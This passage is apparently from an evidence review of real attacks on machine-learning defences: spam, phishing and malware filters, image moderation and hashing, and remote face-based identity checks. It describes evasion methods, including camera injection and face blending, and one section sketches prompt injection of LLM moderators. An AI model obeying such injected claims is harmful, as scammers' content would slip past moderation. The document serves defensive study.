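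Phishers can also keep the page away from the detector through cloaking, where a website shows the fake login page to likely victims and something harmless to automated scanners. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined phishing addresses that Japan's national incident response team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Among the cases where scanners could not retrieve the phishing content, 38.8% involved cloaking or deceptive redirection. In another 37.6%, the site was inaccessible or blocked the scanner, though some of these sites may have gone offline. Cloaking fits the broad definition of exploitation, but a more robust image classifier would not stop it.

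### What Facebook's layers deny an attacker

The good word attacks that needed the fewest words relied on thousands of test messages. Facebook's four layers of defence against spam, described by Apruzzese and colleagues, make that kind of testing difficult.

The automation layer blocks attackers who test many slightly different versions of a post in a short time. The access layer denies them the fake and stolen accounts they would need to spread the tests out. If an attack needs 1,000 tests and each account can make 10 posts a day without attracting attention, the attacker needs one account for 100 days or 100 accounts for one day.

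Very few people buy fake sunglasses from a stranger's post, so a spammer has to post a lot to make money, and the activity layer flags that volume as suspicious. If these three layers work, the application layer mostly deals with ordinary users whose posts break the rules.

Facebook also makes its responses hard to interpret. It may ban the account, delete the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The layers also share information, so the activity layer may allow fewer posts from an account that the access layer flags as slightly suspicious. An attacker trying to learn the content model's boundary therefore gets few responses, and those responses are unreliable.

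Apruzzese and colleagues give no figure for how much spam gets past all four layers. They acknowledge that spammers who post rarely and imitate ordinary users are harder to detect, and they expect the activity layer to miss some of them. They consider this acceptable because such spam is expensive to produce and earns little per post.

### An evasion contest and what query counts hide

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 contest showed that this measure can be misleading. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. A page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a probability of being phishing below 0.1. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries.

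Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, as Apruzzese and colleagues report:

| Place | Queries | When the team finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | By day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages once used 70 queries, so the winners needed the equivalent of fewer than five full submissions. They used about half as many queries as the third-place entrant. But the winners were two people who finished on the last day of the contest, while the third-place entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days. If everyone had worked throughout, the winners would have spent 84 person-days, seven times as many as the third-place entrant.

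The true ratio is uncertain because the winners submitted nothing before day 31, and nobody knows how much they had worked by then. They also benefited from a public leaderboard. Once the third-place entrant had finished, every other team knew that a perfect score was possible and that they needed fewer than 608 queries to beat that entrant. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack, so its 9,982 queries may have taken the least human work.

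A query count is still useful for estimating whether a defence such as Facebook's would detect an attack. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the fourth-place team. But the query count is a poor predictor of whether a criminal would attempt an attack, which depends more on labour and skill. The contest was also easier than real phishing in that the detectors returned exact probabilities. A phisher who wanted to test a page against the commercial detector in the triage study would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

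### Malware and the Cylance bypass

Malware detectors face a version of the good word attack in which the harmless "words" are pieces of text inside a program. In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to get almost any malicious program past Cylance, an antivirus product built around a neural network.

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Cylance's antivirus product measured about 7,000 features of a program and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Many of the features depended on the text in the program. The researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that it gave special treatment to a popular video game. When they added text from the game to a password-stealing tool, its score rose from −852 to 999, although the tool worked as before. Adding the same text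 got all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 past the product, as well as close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the repair of software flaws. Cylance issued a patch within three days, but SecurityWeek reported that the company played down the impact. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution. It thought the patch would stop the published text from working, but that the remaining features would almost certainly let attackers try something similar.

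The Cylance bypass was a level 2 result, but criminals were using a similar trick within months. Early in 2020, researchers found samples of TrickBot, a widespread malware program, that contained text from news stories about President Trump's impeachment. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* reports that the criminals had pasted some of this text into the fields that hold a file's name and description. Vitali Kremez, head of the research group SentinelLabs, compared the trick to the Cylance bypass.

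The criminals may not have learned the technique from Skylight. *Malware tries to trump security software with POTUS impeachment*, a news report on the discovery, describes inserting harmless text from books or articles as a common technique in crypters, the tools criminals use to disguise malware. TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection* reported that by March the samples contained coronavirus news instead. Nobody has established whether the news text got these samples past a particular scanner, so the case supports level 3. It would belong in the strict count if the researchers' method were defined as adding harmless text, but not if the method had to be gradient-based.

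Other criminal methods are cruder. The group behind Emotet, another widespread malware program, made its infected Word files enormous to help them get past antivirus software, according to TechRadar's *Infamous botnet turns to new file pumping tactic to attack users*. Bursztein describes underground services that test a customer's malware against every antivirus product, and others that disguise it automatically and offer a warranty. Criminals can use such services to find out what works without knowing anything about the models. In a 2020 malware evasion contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

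Computed attacks on malware filters have worked in researchers' tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attack on a model that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right scanner. Google had published the model, so the researchers could compute which bytes to change. Changing 13 bytes fooled it in 90% of cases, and with Gmail's permission they delivered a malicious PDF to an account of their own. They first had to remove the file's ".pdf" ending, because Gmail otherwise sent it straight to the PDF scanner. Some recipients' computers might not open a file without that ending. Google has since deployed a defended version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. The paper also says there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradient-based attacks to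 cause harm.

The newest laboratory figures are higher still. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) generated two sets of altered malicious programs, nearly 78,000 in total, which evaded the research classifier EMBER 98% and 92% of the time. In a poisoning test, when mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. This is level 1 evidence, and an attacker would need a way to get false labels into a security company's training data. The VirusTotal incident in MITRE's catalogue suggests that attackers could do this through shared collections of samples, although in that case companies flagged too much rather than too little.

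## Content moderation

Social networks and video sites screen uploads with systems that detect copies of material the platform has already banned and with classifiers for new material. People get past both, and in the best-documented cases they used edits that ordinary photo and video programs can make.

### Fingerprints and classifiers

Platforms detect copies of banned material by computing a short fingerprint of each upload, called a perceptual hash, and comparing it with a database of fingerprints of that material. A simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 cells and writes a 1 for each cell brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for the rest, giving 64 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 bits, while a recompressed copy may differ from the original in only 2 or 3, so the platform might treat any difference of up to 8 bits as a match. Darkening the picture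 barely changes the fingerprint, because the average falls as well. Mirroring it reverses each row of the grid, which might change 25 bits and prevent a match.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse, counts an image as a match if its fingerprint is close to that of a known image. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning people's phones for illegal material, reports that Apple's NeuralHash required identical fingerprints. NeuralHash uses a neural network, while PhotoDNA uses a fixed formula, so strictly speaking, fooling PhotoDNA is not an attack on machine learning. But someone who edits a banned video to get it back online probably doesn't know or care which kind of system is checking it.

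A new picture has no fingerprint in the database, so the platform needs a classifier. Yahoo's open-source detector of sexual images, for example, gives each picture a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.2 means the picture is probably safe, and a score above 0.8 means it is probably explicit. The platform has to decide what to do with pictures that score in between.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

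In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. In the company's own account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen attributed this to a shortage of similar videos to train on. That was an ordinary error, since nothing suggests the gunman disguised the video. Facebook then removed the video and added its fingerprint to the matching system's database, so later copies had to get past that system.

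In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch attack, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. Matching at upload stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook found that day. The true share must be lower, because the total excludes copies that nobody found. If there were another 300,000 of those, the share would be 67%. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that copies were still on Facebook a year later.

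Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch attack video. Rosen wrote that a core group kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection, while many other people accidentally made the video harder to match, for example by filming a television screen with a phone. Screen recordings were especially difficult, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), and Facebook began matching the soundtrack as well as the picture.

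This is level 4 evidence, because Rosen gives the deliberate edits as one reason why copies got through. It doesn't show how common deliberate evasion was, which could account for anywhere from a few hundred to most of the 300,000 late removals. Facebook apparently had trouble telling adversaries from unwitting posters too, as NZ Herald's *Facebook responds* describes a US$7.5 million research partnership with three universities that was partly meant to distinguish them. The known edits were cuts and re-recordings, and there is no sign that anyone computed a change to the video, so the strict count of confirmed cases is zero.

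### Pornographic advertisements

The most detailed study of evasion on social networks, *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), examined advertisements for pornography and other illicit products. The researchers collected 4.04 million pictures in 2018 from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that prohibit explicit images. Their software looked for pictures containing text or a QR code, located each person in them, and examined that part of the picture separately. This works because advertisers must leave some of the picture recognizable to attract customers. The researchers then ran the explicit pictures through commercial and open-source detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the pictures that at least one detector missed.

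The researchers ended up with 4,353 pictures, about 1 in every 930 they had collected. Of these, 35.6% got past all four detectors, and the best detector, Yahoo's, caught only 39.7%. These figures understate how well the detectors find pornography in general, because the researchers had left out every picture that all four caught.

| Edit | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
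| Covering part of the body | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many advertisers combined edits. To see which edits worked, Yuan and colleagues applied five of them to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and tested the Google and Yahoo detectors on the results. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees did not, possibly because the training data contained few pictures tilted at angles in between. Green pictures were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, which suggests that both detectors relied partly on skin colour.

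The researchers also searched for gradient-based attacks by looking for pictures with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To test their search software, they computed 200 adversarial examples that all got past Yahoo's detector, and the software caught 196. This is a better check than most studies of real attackers include, but the search would have missed an advertiser who computed noise that people could see or that fooled only one detector. There are therefore no confirmed cases, but some doubt remains about the 2,130 noisy pictures.

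*Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (June 2019) reported that simple edits, similar to the advertisers' tricks, defeat commercial image classifiers. The advertisers can't have learned the method from that paper, because their pictures date from March to August 2018.

The pictures were live on platforms that ban them, so this looks like level 4. It is less clear how much the edits contributed to that. Baidu's detector recognised 1,546 of the 4,353 pictures, and only 958 of the 4,353 came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the recognised pictures were on Baidu's own forum, Tieba. Either Baidu wasn't running that detector on every upload, or it was slow to act on the results. By the end of August 2018 it had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, so a spammer whose picture passed the image check could still lose the account, as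 with Facebook's layered defence.

The count also depends heavily on whether versions of the same image are counted separately. One campaign accounted for 1,325 of the pictures, and 1,238 of those were versions of a single image. A smaller search of 80,000 pictures on Twitter found 6 such advertisements, about one-fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese platforms. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

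### Substitute words and copyright matching

In more than 200 of the pictures, the same advertisers replaced a term that a text filter might look for. They wrote "vx" for the messaging app WeChat in 39 pictures, because the letters suggest the sound of its Chinese name, and "penguin" for the app QQ in 18, after its icon. They also distorted QR codes. ZBar, a common open-source scanner, could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes, although WeChat's scanner could.

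The word substitutions support only level 3, since Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether any filter missed the altered text. Researchers' attacks on text classifiers also replace words, but they typically use a program to search for the replacement that changes the score most, while puns could be enough for advertisers. Substitute words are also hard to count because they turn into slang. A teenager who writes "unalive" instead of "kill" on TikTok may be avoiding a filter or just writing the way friends do.

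Evasion of copyright matching has the weakest evidence of the cases here, although mirrored television episodes are a familiar sight on YouTube. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with reference files that film studios and record companies supply. To get past it, people mirror or crop the picture, add a border, or change the speed and pitch of the sound. These edits resemble the simple transformations in the research literature and require no access to the matching system. Some may not be meant to evade detection, since a sped-up song may be a remix. The episodes that stay up are informal evidence for level 4, but a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many disguised uploads the system blocked.

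Better matching software can identify some edited videos. SPLC, an American civil-rights organisation, used the commercial tool Pex to trace attack videos across more than 20 platforms. Pex can match samples as short as one second, even in distorted files. The Christchurch video was still a problem because the gunman had played music during much of the attack, and a tool that matches sound could presumably match unrelated videos containing the same song.

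### Forged matches

An attacker can also alter a harmless picture until its fingerprint matches that of a banned one, and the platform may then punish whoever posts it. This became a public concern in August 2021, when Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check customers' photographs for known abuse images. People extracted NeuralHash from the iPhone's operating system and produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* reports tests that forced such matches in more than 90% of cases.

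There is no known malicious use of a forged NeuralHash match, but this is very weak evidence that attackers wouldn't try it. Apple abandoned its scanning plan without switching the scanning on, so a forged match would have had no effect. The demonstrations belong at level 1.

PhotoDNA is a better test because platforms use it. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) derived a mathematical description of PhotoDNA and used gradient-based methods to forge matches. They could also alter a picture imperceptibly so that it no longer matched. Their attacks succeeded in nearly all cases and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. They attacked the fingerprint function rather than a platform that uses it, so the result falls a little short of level 2.

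Researchers had disagreed about how easily a banned picture can avoid a match. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) reported success with more than 99.9% of images. Platforms could respond by accepting looser matches, but the paper estimated that a threshold loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images wrongly every day. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Facebook's PDQ fairly robust. *Separating fact from fiction*, by the IWF, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, also maintains that such systems can recognise pictures altered to evade them. Deryck and colleagues knew the formula, so the newer result probably matters more for a skilled attacker than for someone who just crops a picture.

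No malicious use of a forged PhotoDNA match seems to have been reported either. One likely reason is that the same damage can be done more easily. As Educated Guesswork explains, a forger needs a fingerprint that is in the database. The obvious way to get one is to have the banned picture, and a person who has it can simply post it. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* reports that members of hacking and fraud groups on Discord, a chat platform, did this to get their rivals' servers shut down. This doesn't count as exploiting an adversarial vulnerability, because the system correctly identified what they uploaded.

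A malfunction on Discord in 2026 could easily be mistaken for an attack. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records more than 8,000 accounts wrongly banned after their owners posted harmless pictures such as spreadsheets and chessboards. In a statement that donn copied into a forum thread, *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, Discord explained that similarity matching produces false positives, so staff review each match while the system pauses the user's uploads. A bug had turned these pauses into bans and kept them in place after staff cleared the accounts. Nobody had forged images to trigger the matches. When it works, staff review also makes such forgery less useful, because a reviewer can see that the picture is harmless.

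### Moderation by language models

Platforms have started to use language models as moderators. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models. A language model that reads posts could be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. For example, a scammer might add a line to a post claiming that a human moderator has already approved the post.

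No confirmed attack of this kind on the moderation of ordinary posts appears to be public. In the nearest known case, hidden text was aimed at an AI system that reviewed advertisements, and a later section covers it with other hidden instructions. Most public complaints are about mistakes. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described users who lost accounts in error and often could appeal only to more AI. In November, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

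Meta answered that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations. Both figures are averages, and an average over ordinary posts does not predict how a system handles posts designed to fool it. If the employees are right about other languages, someone might evade the systems just by translating a post. Smaller teams of human reviewers are also less likely to notice the evasion.

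### Removal counts and prevalence samples

Platforms mostly publish how much content they remove, and this number can rise even as a larger share of banned content gets through. Suppose users upload 1.2 million banned pictures in spring and the platform removes 1 million. In autumn they upload 2 million and it removes 1.5 million. Removals have gone up by half, but the share that got through, which outsiders can't see, has risen from 17% to 25%.

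Some platforms, including Meta and YouTube, also estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to material breaking the rules. Reviewers label what was on the screen in a random sample of views. Meta publishes its estimates in half-yearly enforcement reports (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Because the sample doesn't depend on what the filter caught, it includes material that the filter missed.

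Prevalence sampling is much less useful for measuring deliberate evasion. If 5 of 10,000 sampled views break the rules, prevalence is 0.05%, with a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.12%. If the picture in one of those five views shows signs of deliberate editing, the estimate for evasion is 0.01%, with a range from almost zero to about 0.06%. At that rate, reviewers would have to label about a million views to find 100 with signs of evasion.

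Sampling by views also misses material that does harm even when few people see it. The original Christchurch video was viewed about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it. If Facebook's users viewed 10 billion posts that day, a sample of 10,000 views would have had about a 1 in 250 chance of including it. Reviewers can also miss coded words for the same reason a filter does, and they usually can't tell whether a picture was blurred to disguise it or is just a bad photograph. Yuan and colleagues could be more confident about intent because they studied pornographic advertisements, in which added noise and a QR code are unlikely to be accidental.

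## Face recognition and identity checks

Criminals have repeatedly passed remote identity checks, the automated procedures that let people open a bank account or register with a government office from a phone. Police and prosecutors have given dates, methods and amounts for several of these frauds, so the evidence is better than for most evasions of spam or image filters.

### How a remote identity check works

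A typical check has four steps:

1. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software looks for signs of forgery.
2. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video.
3. A liveness test judges whether a living person is in front of the camera.
4. A face recogniser compares the selfie with the photograph on the document.

Passive liveness tests only examine the picture, while active ones require the applicant to blink or turn their head. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, treat the document check, the liveness test and the recogniser as separate subsystems, and an attacker can target any of them.

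| Attack | What the attacker does | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Puts a different photograph on someone else's identity card | Document check |
| Presentation attack | Shows the camera a printout, a screen or a mask | Liveness test |
| Camera injection | Replaces the camera's signal with prepared video | Liveness test, or software that verifies the camera |
| Face swap | Puts the victim's face over the attacker's in a picture or live video | Liveness test, or the recogniser if the swap is poor |

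Criminals can combine these, for example by injecting a face swap into the system. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, explains that showing a face swap to the camera on a screen works badly because the picture loses quality and good liveness tests easily detect screens. Injection avoids both problems. One method uses a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions. The impostor can play prepared pictures or video, or sit in front of a real camera while a program swaps the face in real time.

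Active tests make prepared video less useful if the instructions are unpredictable. Suppose a bank asks for three gestures, each chosen at random from nodding, shaking the head, blinking and opening the mouth. There are 64 possible sequences, so a single prepared video would fit about 1 check in 64. An attacker could get around this by preparing a clip of each gesture and playing the clips on demand. An attacker using a live face swap can perform the requested gestures themselves.

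The recogniser can also be fooled by a picture that blends two people's faces. It converts each face into a list of numbers and accepts two pictures as the same person if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, two photographs of one person are usually about 0.4 apart, and two strangers are about 1.0 apart. A picture that blends two strangers' faces equally might be about 0.5 from each of them, so the recogniser would match it to both. Real blends aren't exactly halfway, but they still match both people if they are less than 0.6 from each.

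### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

The best-known camera injection fraud took place in Shanghai, where two people surnamed Wu and Zhou had been operating since 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths.

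They then passed a government-run identity check with a modified phone. One suspect said that the phone's camera did not start during the check, and the system received the prepared video instead. Passing the check let the group's shell company issue fake tax invoices to its clients. The recogniser correctly matched the faces in the videos, but the system wrongly accepted animated photographs as living people.

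The prosecutors' figure, 500 million yuan or about $76.2 million, was the value of the fake invoices. MITRE (2023) put the losses at over $77 million, and AVID (2023), an entry in a database of AI failures, states that the two fraudsters collected that amount. But a company that buys a fake invoice typically uses it to pay less tax, so the government loses only part of the invoice's value, and the sellers earn a fee. If the unpaid tax came to 10% of the invoices' value, for example, the government lost about $7.6 million.

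Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that two people received jail sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800). Zhu does not name them, but the district, the method and the value of the invoices match.

The case supports level 5, documented harm, although the amount is uncertain. It also seems to predate much of the relevant research. PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware*, which reproduces MITRE's data, dates the case to January 2020, while *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) dates the first systematic security assessment of commercial face liveness services to 2023. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a study in which an animated face made from a single photograph could get past representative commercial systems.

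BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes another Chinese case, in which a seller offered photographs matching particular identity-card numbers for only about 15 to 20 yuan each. People who bought personal information from the seller's group used it to make similar videos of nodding, blinking faces.

### Bank accounts, loans and digital certificates

Later cases show more variety in method. Several involve deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures or videos of real people.

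| Place and date | Method | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, September 2022 to July 2023 | Face swaps with at least eight stolen identity cards | Loans of HK$70,000 or HK$200,000, depending on the report | Police arrested 6 people |
| Hong Kong, April 2025 | Altered photographs on at least 21 lost identity cards | 30 of 44 applications for bank accounts succeeded | Police arrested 8 people |
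| Hong Kong, September 2024 to April 2025 | Members' faces blended into photographs on lost identity cards | Suspected laundering of more than HK$190 million | Police arrested 22 people |
| Netherlands, trial in 2026 | Doctored selfies with other people's identity documents | 46 bank accounts | 30 months in prison, 6 of them suspended |
| Spain, August 2026 | Live face swaps and forged documents | 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people | Police arrested 1 person |

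The April 2025 arrests in Hong Kong are especially informative because police reported the number of attempts. According to AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025), the group used AI to blend a scammer's face with the one on the identity card in half of the successful applications, and simply replaced the card's photograph with the scammer's own in the other half. Police did not say how many attempts of each kind failed, so it is unclear which method worked better.

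Chief Inspector Sun Yi-ki said that the group uploaded a scammer's selfie with the card bearing the blended photograph. If the selfie showed a real person, a liveness test would have had no fake to detect. Where the group had simply replaced the card's photograph, the face recogniser correctly matched it to the selfie. The banks' error was accepting an altered card. The group used the accounts to take out loans and make credit card purchases totalling HK$860,000, and to launder more than HK$1.2 million.

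South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* describes another group that used blended faces and gives a much larger amount, HK$190 million. But that is how much police suspected the group of laundering, and some of it may have come from crimes unrelated to face recognition.

Reports of the 2023 Hong Kong case give different figures. Lo, in *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*, reports at least 20 loan applications using face swaps, of which lenders approved one, for HK$70,000. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports up to 90 loan applications, of which lenders approved four, for HK$200,000. Both could be right if the group used face swaps for only some of its applications. In both reports, lenders approved about 5% of the applications. The share that passed the face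 check was probably higher, since lenders can also reject applicants because of income or debts. The group also opened 54 bank accounts.

The Dutch fraudster targeted the bank ABN AMRO. He got some of the identity documents by advertising a flat and asking interested people for copies, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He then submitted doctored pictures of his own face as selfies. The bank discovered the fraud after one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man.

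Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud* reports that a court convicted a deepfake fraudster in June 2026 and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The headline of van Dijke (2026), *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*, gives the same sentence and puts the number of bank accounts he opened at almost 50. Investigators linked the accounts to scams in which criminals phone people and pretend to be their bank. It isn't publicly known whether he uploaded doctored selfies or injected them through a virtual camera, so the case is evidence of face swapping but not necessarily of injection.

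The Spanish case is better evidence of live swapping. The suspect wanted digital certificates, which people can use to sign documents legally. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he allegedly used a custom lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine documents during live video checks. Then his face-changing software briefly failed and the camera captured his real face. The 38 attempts support level 3, because SC Media does not report how many succeeded. It also isn't clear whether software or an employee judged the video.

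None of these cases gives an exploitation rate, because the reports don't include the total number of applications the banks received. The success rate of 30 out of 44 covers one group's applications, and police are more likely to hear about groups that succeed.

### Attacks on the recogniser itself

Researchers have attacked face recognisers more directly by printing computed patterns on glasses frames and on patches worn on a hat or forehead. The pattern changes the list of numbers that the recogniser computes from the wearer's face, either to hide who they are or to make them match a particular person. It has to keep working after printing, and when the wearer moves or the light changes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attacks against facial recognition systems* (2023) reviews the literature on such threats.

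PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an attack by MITRE's red team, which attacks systems to test them. The team demonstrated a physical attack on a commercial face identification service to try to make it mistake one person for another. This is level 2 evidence, and MITRE labels it an exercise.

The criminals in the cases above used simpler methods. The two face-recognition frauds in MITRE's catalogue involved animated photographs and a wig, and no report of the later cases mentions a pattern computed to fool the recogniser. The strict count among these cases is therefore zero counting only gradient-based attacks, but higher if it includes face blending, which is also a standard research attack. Blending software uses AI, but it only has to produce a convincing face and needs no information about the bank's recogniser.

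Another laboratory attack uses a master face, which is built to match many people. If a recogniser wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers, an ordinary stranger's picture would match about 1 of 10,000 accounts, while a master face that matched 5% of people would match 500. This could help a thief who has found a locked phone and doesn't know what its owner looks like. It is much less useful to someone who has stolen an identity card, because the photograph on the card shows what the victim looks like.

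*When AI Meets Wall Street* warns that attacks by repeated queries could also work against identity-check services, even those that return only a decision. But each query to a bank's own system might require a new application, which would be slow and conspicuous. The attack would be much easier for someone who could buy access to the same recogniser elsewhere.

### Tests of the separate parts

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for document checks, liveness detection and face matching. The results suggest that face matching is the strongest of the three.

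| Part | Systems tested | Systems that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 16 | 10, on all measures |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3, for stopping attacks |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1, for stopping attacks |
| Document check | 7 | 2, for rejecting forgeries |

The matching results come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The thresholds differed between parts, so the table is only a rough comparison.

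The best passive liveness system let through 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

The document checks performed worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forged ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. These results make it less surprising that the Hong Kong groups succeeded by altering identity cards.

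Liveness tests can also become harder for genuine users to pass in dim light. Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers with three kinds of smartphone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. Seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone in office lighting, but only one did in dim light. Another system rejected no genuine users in office lighting but 66% in dim light on one phone. The study did not measure how many attacks got through, but a bank that loses customers this way has a reason to loosen the test, which would probably let more attacks through.

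Presentation attack tests reveal little about injection attacks, which have their own European testing standard, CEN/TS 18099. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) states that the standard does not cover presentation attacks, so a company needs both kinds of test. Carta, who edited the standard, explains that a laboratory calls an attack "exploited" once it can reproduce it. A test report that mentions exploited attacks is therefore level 2 evidence and does not show that criminals have used them.

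Several companies have announced perfect test results. In April 2026, the laboratory BixeLab made 600 injection attempts against Aware's liveness product, and none succeeded, according to *Aware’s Intelligent Liveness Blocks 600 Injection Attacks, Achieves 0% Error Rate*. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every attempt in 40 days of independent testing.

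If Aware's 600 attempts were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. But the laboratory used 10 kinds of fake material and 4 ways of injecting them, so there were at most 40 combinations. If attempts with the same combination nearly always have the same result, the test is closer to 40 observations, and the bound rises to 7.5%. Even the higher bound doesn't cover methods the laboratory didn't try. Companies that do badly on these tests also have little reason to publish their results.

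Asking people to make random gestures helps against live face swaps, but some gestures work better than others. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested them in 108 sessions with genuine users and attackers. Head turns and combinations of gestures seemed to work best, while facial expressions gave no clear improvement. Against one face-swapping program, asking people to cover part of their face worked worse than asking them to keep still.

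### Growth figures and mixed categories

Companies that sell identity checks often publish large growth figures. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites a finding by Entrust, one such company, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. Carta cites iProov's figure of a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024 and Gartner's figure of a 200% rise in 2023. None of these figures is given with the number of checks, so rates can't be calculated.

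The number of attacks a company detects depends on how many checks it runs, what share of them are attacks, and what share of the attacks it notices. A 783% rise means 8.83 times as many detections. If new customers tripled the number of checks and a better detector doubled the share of attacks noticed, these changes together would multiply detections by 6, and the share of checks that were attacks would have risen by only about 47%. If neither had changed, that share would have risen by the full 783%. The growth figure alone doesn't show which happened.

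Deepfakes can account for a large share of fraud attempts and still be rare among all identity checks. Brightside, which sells training against such scams, mentions estimates that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, and warns that most such numbers come from companies selling deepfake detection. If 1 in 200 checks were fraudulent and one in five of those used deepfakes, 1 in 1,000 checks would involve a deepfake.

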